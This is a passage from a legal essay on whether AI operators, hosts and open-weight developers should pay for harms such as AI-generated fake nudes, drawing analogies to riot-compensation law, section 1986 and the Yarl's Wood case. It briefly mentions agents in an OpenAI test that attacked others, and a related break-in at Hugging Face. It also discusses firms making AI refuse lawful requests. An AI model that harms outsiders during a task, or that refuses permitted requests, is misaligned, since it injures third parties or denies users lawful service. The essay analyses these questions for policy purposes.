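The final version, now section 1986 of Title 42 of the US Code, applies to certain conspiracies, mostly against people's civil rights. Anyone who knows that a wrong planned in such a conspiracy is about to happen, can help prevent it, and neglects or refuses to do so must pay for the harm that "reasonable diligence" could have prevented. The victim has a year to sue, and the family of someone who died can recover at most $5,000.

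This rule puts the cost on the person whose decision mattered. It suits a case like Willie Earle's, in which the jailer could have refused the mob.

Section 1986 is weak because it requires knowledge. A man who leaves the room when his friends start planning an attack may owe nothing. An AI law with the same wording would let off an operator that had no filter and read no complaints. It might also have let off OpenAI for failing to act on the alert of 27 June 2026, because staff could have stopped the test but may not have known that the agents would attack anyone.

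### Who was in charge at Yarl's Wood?

The companies that claimed for the fire at Yarl's Wood had built and run the detention centre, unlike ordinary neighbours of a riot. Yarl's Wood Immigration Ltd built it under a contract with the Home Office, the British interior ministry, and hired a related company, GSL, to run it. Both belonged to Group 4, a security group, and bore the risk of damage under the contracts. They and their insurers claimed compensation from the police authority under the 1886 Act.

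Soon after the fire, The Independent reported that the local Member of Parliament had objected that the police were "the last people to be responsible", because they could not enter the centre unless its operator invited them.

Mr Justice Beatson's 2008 judgment, which the Court of Appeal later reversed, describes a confused chain of command. The police began the night outside the centre, where they guarded the perimeter fence and caught a group of detainees who broke out. During the riot they took control of the whole centre from GSL, the company in charge of it, which thought the prison service had ordered the handover. GSL's staff also had limited legal powers because, unlike prison officers, they did not have those of a police constable.

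Beatson refused the claim because he thought the riot laws were meant to let local owners recover their losses from the body that should have protected them. The two companies had their own legal powers and duties to keep order in the centre, so they were not the kind of owner Parliament meant to compensate. If they could claim, one body responsible for order would be recovering its losses from another whose responsibility was "broadly equivalent, but not identical".

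He also pointed out that the state had never claimed for a prison riot, though rebuilding Strangeways prison in Manchester after a 1990 riot cost about £55 million. The Court of Appeal understood his concern to be that the government might otherwise be able to pass its own losses to local taxpayers by hiring a contractor.

The Court of Appeal allowed the claim to go ahead in October 2009. The Act promised compensation to "any person" who had suffered a loss, and the court held that it applied inside the centre as well as outside. Lord Justice Rix accepted that the operator and the police shared responsibility for order, but he described the operator's powers to control a riot as "severely constrained" (Ilston, 2009, *Bedfordshire Police Authority faces damages costs for Yarl's Wood riot*). The judges left a later trial to decide whether the police owed anything on the facts and, if so, how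 much.

The operator had argued that the Act already dealt with owners who were partly to blame, because it let the authority reduce their compensation. Reducing compensation has an advantage over excluding these owners completely. If the loss was £32 million and the authority cut the payment by 40 per cent because of poor precautions, the operator would bear £12.8 million and the police £19.2 million, so before insurance both would have a financial reason to prevent the next fire. Under Beatson's ruling the operator would bear the whole loss, and the police would have no financial reason to help.

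Parliament has since adopted Beatson's result. The Riot Compensation Act 2016 excludes riots in prisons, immigration removal centres and some secure hospitals. The official notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2016), explain that "another party has responsibility for maintaining order" there.

A similar dispute could arise over AI if an operator paid the victim of a fake nude and then asked its computing supplier to contribute. On Beatson's reasoning, the operator would get nothing, because keeping order in its own service was its job. On the appeal judges' reasoning, it might recover something, but its case would be weaker than Group 4's, because an operator can refuse a request without a power of arrest. The supplier could make the same complaint as the Member of Parliament, that it was an outsider with no right of entry.

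### Four differences between a neighbour and an operator

| | Resident of a hundred | Host, such as an app store | AI operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the means of harm | None; could resist the crowd or fetch help | Can remove an app, but does not see each request | Its software carries out each request and could refuse it |
| Profit from the activity | None | Often a commission or a fee | Often subscriptions, fees or advertising |
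| Choice to be involved | Little; could leave only by moving house | Chooses which apps to list | Chose to offer the tool and can withdraw it |
| Number of payers | Hundreds or thousands | Usually a few firms | Usually one firm |

Control is the most important difference. Rioters could pull down a barn without the neighbours' help, but an app cannot make a fake nude unless the operator's system generates the image. The comparison with neighbours is therefore a poor defence for the operator, which is more like a firm that rents out a crane with a driver who pulls down whatever house the customer points at.

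Profit affects the fairness of a charge and the incentive it creates. Most residents gained nothing from a riot, so even a small charge gave them a reason to want it stopped. An operator may earn money from misuse, so a charge has to exceed those earnings before the operator gains by preventing it. The operator can also add the expected cost of the charge to its prices, which a householder could not do. But profit cannot be essential to liability, because a free tool can do as much harm as a paid one.

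An operator that dislikes the risk can close its service or leave out a feature. This makes it fairer to make the operator pay than a resident who was born in the hundred. It also makes lawful users more likely to lose a tool they value, because a nervous firm can withdraw it.

Sharing the charge along a chain of AI firms would bring back the free-rider problem, which a single payer avoids. Suppose a filter costs £150,000 a month and prevents £400,000 of harm. An operator that owes all the damages gains £250,000 by installing it. If five firms share the damages equally, the filter saves each of them only £80,000, so none will pay for it alone. They could agree to split the cost, but charging the operator first, on the model of the 1585 robbery act, would be simpler.

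The case for charging an operator is stronger than the case for charging a neighbour on all four points, so someone could think the Riot Act is unjust to residents and still want xAI to pay for harm from Grok's pictures.

### Ordinary duties of people who run risky things

Under vicarious liability, the law already makes employers pay for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employers did nothing wrong. Rix connected this with riot compensation, saying that those who pay under strict liability are often "standing in the shoes of the wrongdoers themselves", partly because their duty is to prevent the harm. Hodge later quoted this passage but gave it limited weight.

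The US Supreme Court identified two main justifications for vicarious liability, both of which supporters of Sherman's amendment had used. One is that employers who bear the cost of accidents may prevent more of them. The other is that a whole community can bear a loss more easily than one victim. Neither explains why a particular employer should pay rather than the firm next door. A third justification is the employer's right to control the worker, but the Court said this right is apparently not enough by itself.

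A better explanation is that the employee was doing the employer's work. This also separates an AI operator from a neighbour, because making pictures is the operator's business, while the rioters were not doing the hundred's work.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin apply this kind of reasoning to AI. Many legal rules depend on what a wrongdoer intended, and Ayres and Balkin think today's AI programs have no intentions in the human sense. A firm might therefore escape liability by replacing a person with a program. Ayres and Balkin would judge the people behind the program by objective standards, usually whether those people took reasonable care.

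They describe three grounds for making someone pay:

- Someone who uses a program to act for him answers for what it does, as an employer answers for an employee.
- Someone who trains, designs or supervises a program carelessly answers for the resulting harm.
- Someone who hosts a program for other people to use must make it reasonably safe, if the risk to users or strangers is foreseeable.

"Hosting" here includes offering a program to the public, so it covers operators such as xAI as well as some firms that only store a program for others.

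Suppose a photo studio employs a retoucher, who makes a fake nude of a woman because a customer asks for one. If making the picture is a legal wrong, the studio is probably liable for what its employee did. On Ayres and Balkin's view, replacing the retoucher with software should not reduce the care the studio owes.

The comparison with an employee is less clear when a customer gives the instructions. One could say that the software acted for the customer, in which case the first ground makes the customer who misused it pay, not the studio. The third ground avoids this difficulty because it depends on whether the studio offered a reasonably safe tool. The break-in at Hugging Face involved no customer, so even the first ground supports making OpenAI pay.

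Ayres and Balkin say that designers should be responsible for foreseeable misuse. In their main example, a user asks a chatbot to list someone's crimes and it invents some. They expect the designer to choose training material carefully, test the system, filter harmful answers and keep improving it. A warning to users would not excuse a careless design. If one firm trained the model, a second adapted it and a third offered it to the public, each firm's duties would depend on its role.

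One proposal for copyright is something like a safe harbour. It would protect a firm that had reasonable filters on requests and results, kept them up to date, and removed material when copyright owners asked. The filters would not have to be perfect. A similar rule for fake nudes would give operators less reason to over-block than strict liability would.

Ayres and Balkin's argument is less convincing on intent. The law sometimes requires proof of what a speaker intended because people who fear lawsuits may keep quiet. Ayres and Balkin reply that a program has no such fear. But the firm that runs it does, and may make it refuse lawful requests. They recognise that listeners have rights too, but say little about how to protect listeners from over-cautious firms.

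They give good reasons for making operators take care, but only limited support for strict liability. They would apply strict liability to a program where the law already applies it to a person doing the same thing. Anyone who wants operators to pay for all misuse needs a further argument, such as that liability would give them an incentive to invent better filters.

### Which AI firms resemble the hundred?

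Hosts with partial control, such as app stores, resemble neighbours more closely than AI operators do. An app store did not make the harmful picture, just as residents did not pull down the house. Both are close to the wrongdoer, may hear about trouble early, and can do something about it, though doing so burdens them. A store may also have to act against a popular app that most people use lawfully, as residents had to confront people they knew.

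The match is not exact, because a store can exclude an app and often takes a share of its income. A computing supplier that cannot see its customers' work is closer to a county without police. Blair's objection has some force here, because a law that forbade the supplier to look at customers' files and then charged it for their contents would require something it could not do. Lawmakers could avoid this by giving hosts a specific task within their power, such as checking who rents large amounts of computing or testing photo apps before listing them, and charging only the hosts that neglect it.

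A rule for hosts could follow section 1986 and make them pay if they knew of the misuse, could have stopped it and did not try. California's rule for suppliers is close to this. Its weakness, as with notice rules generally, is that hosts gain little by looking for misuse.

### Control without knowledge of each use

Operators can object that they control the system without knowing what every customer is doing with it. Employees don't read most requests. Even someone who did read them might not know whether a woman in a photograph had agreed to the edit, or was the customer herself.

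Mr Justice Lyell based his limit on riot compensation on a related idea. He said, in a passage that the Court of Appeal quoted, that there was "nothing secret or furtive" about a riotous crowd. A man who makes one fake at home acts furtively, but the many pictures Grok produced on a public website were at least as visible as a crowd. This is a reason to treat an operator more leniently for an isolated misuse than for a pattern it could hardly have missed.

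An operator can also reduce a risk without knowing which customers create it. In the earlier example of a host choosing between two filters, filter A prevented an average of 40p of harm per use and blocked lawful uses worth 2p. If it also cost 5p per use to run, the total cost would be 7p, so a reasonable operator would install it. Courts make this kind of comparison when deciding whether a product's design is defective, and Ayres and Balkin recommend the same test for AI.

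Employers are in a similar position. A delivery company does not know which driver will crash, but it knows roughly how many crashes to expect and can check the brakes. An AI operator's filter is, if anything, easier to supervise than a driver, because the firm chooses one set of rules and applies it to everyone. In *Monell*, the US Supreme Court held that a city must pay when its own policy or custom causes the injury, but not merely because it employs a wrongdoer. By analogy, an operator's decision to let a chatbot undress people in photographs looks much more like a policy than one employee's mistake.

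The objection is stronger when a picture's lawfulness depends on consent. An operator could refuse all such edits, which would frustrate some lawful users, or ask users to prove that they are the person in the photograph, which would make them hand over more personal information. A court should consider these drawbacks before calling an operator careless.

### Control that ends when a developer publishes the weights

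A developer that has published open weights cannot refuse a request and may not know that anyone has made one. Under a rule like section 1986, it would usually owe nothing, because it no longer has the power to prevent the wrong.

Manufacturers also lose control of a product when they sell it, so American product law considers whether the product was defective when it was sold or distributed. A court could likewise judge a developer by what it knew and could have done on the day it published the model. The court could consider whether the developer tested how easily people could make fake nudes, and whether it could have removed nude images from the training data at a reasonable cost. Some of the duties that Ayres and Balkin propose fit this approach, but their duty to keep updating a system does not, because the developer cannot change copies that other people hold.

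If liability depended only on a firm's present control, a developer could avoid it by giving control away, as some file-sharing companies tried to do. Courts would remove that advantage if they also judged the decision to publish the tool, and the developer would still not have to pay for everything strangers later did with it.

Other people also gain control over a model after its publication. Someone who builds a public app on it can refuse requests, and someone who retrains it to remove its safeguards has made a new decision that a court can judge. A court has no one else to hold liable mainly when the misuser runs the model at home, because he is then also the operator.

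It would still be hard to work out how much harm a release had caused. Suppose people use a new open model to make 1,000 fakes a month, but would have made 950 of them with older models they already had. Withholding the new model would have prevented only 50. A developer could fairly ask a court to take this into account. But if courts always accepted that argument, most of the liability would fall on whichever developer published first, so developers would have a reason to wait for someone else to publish.
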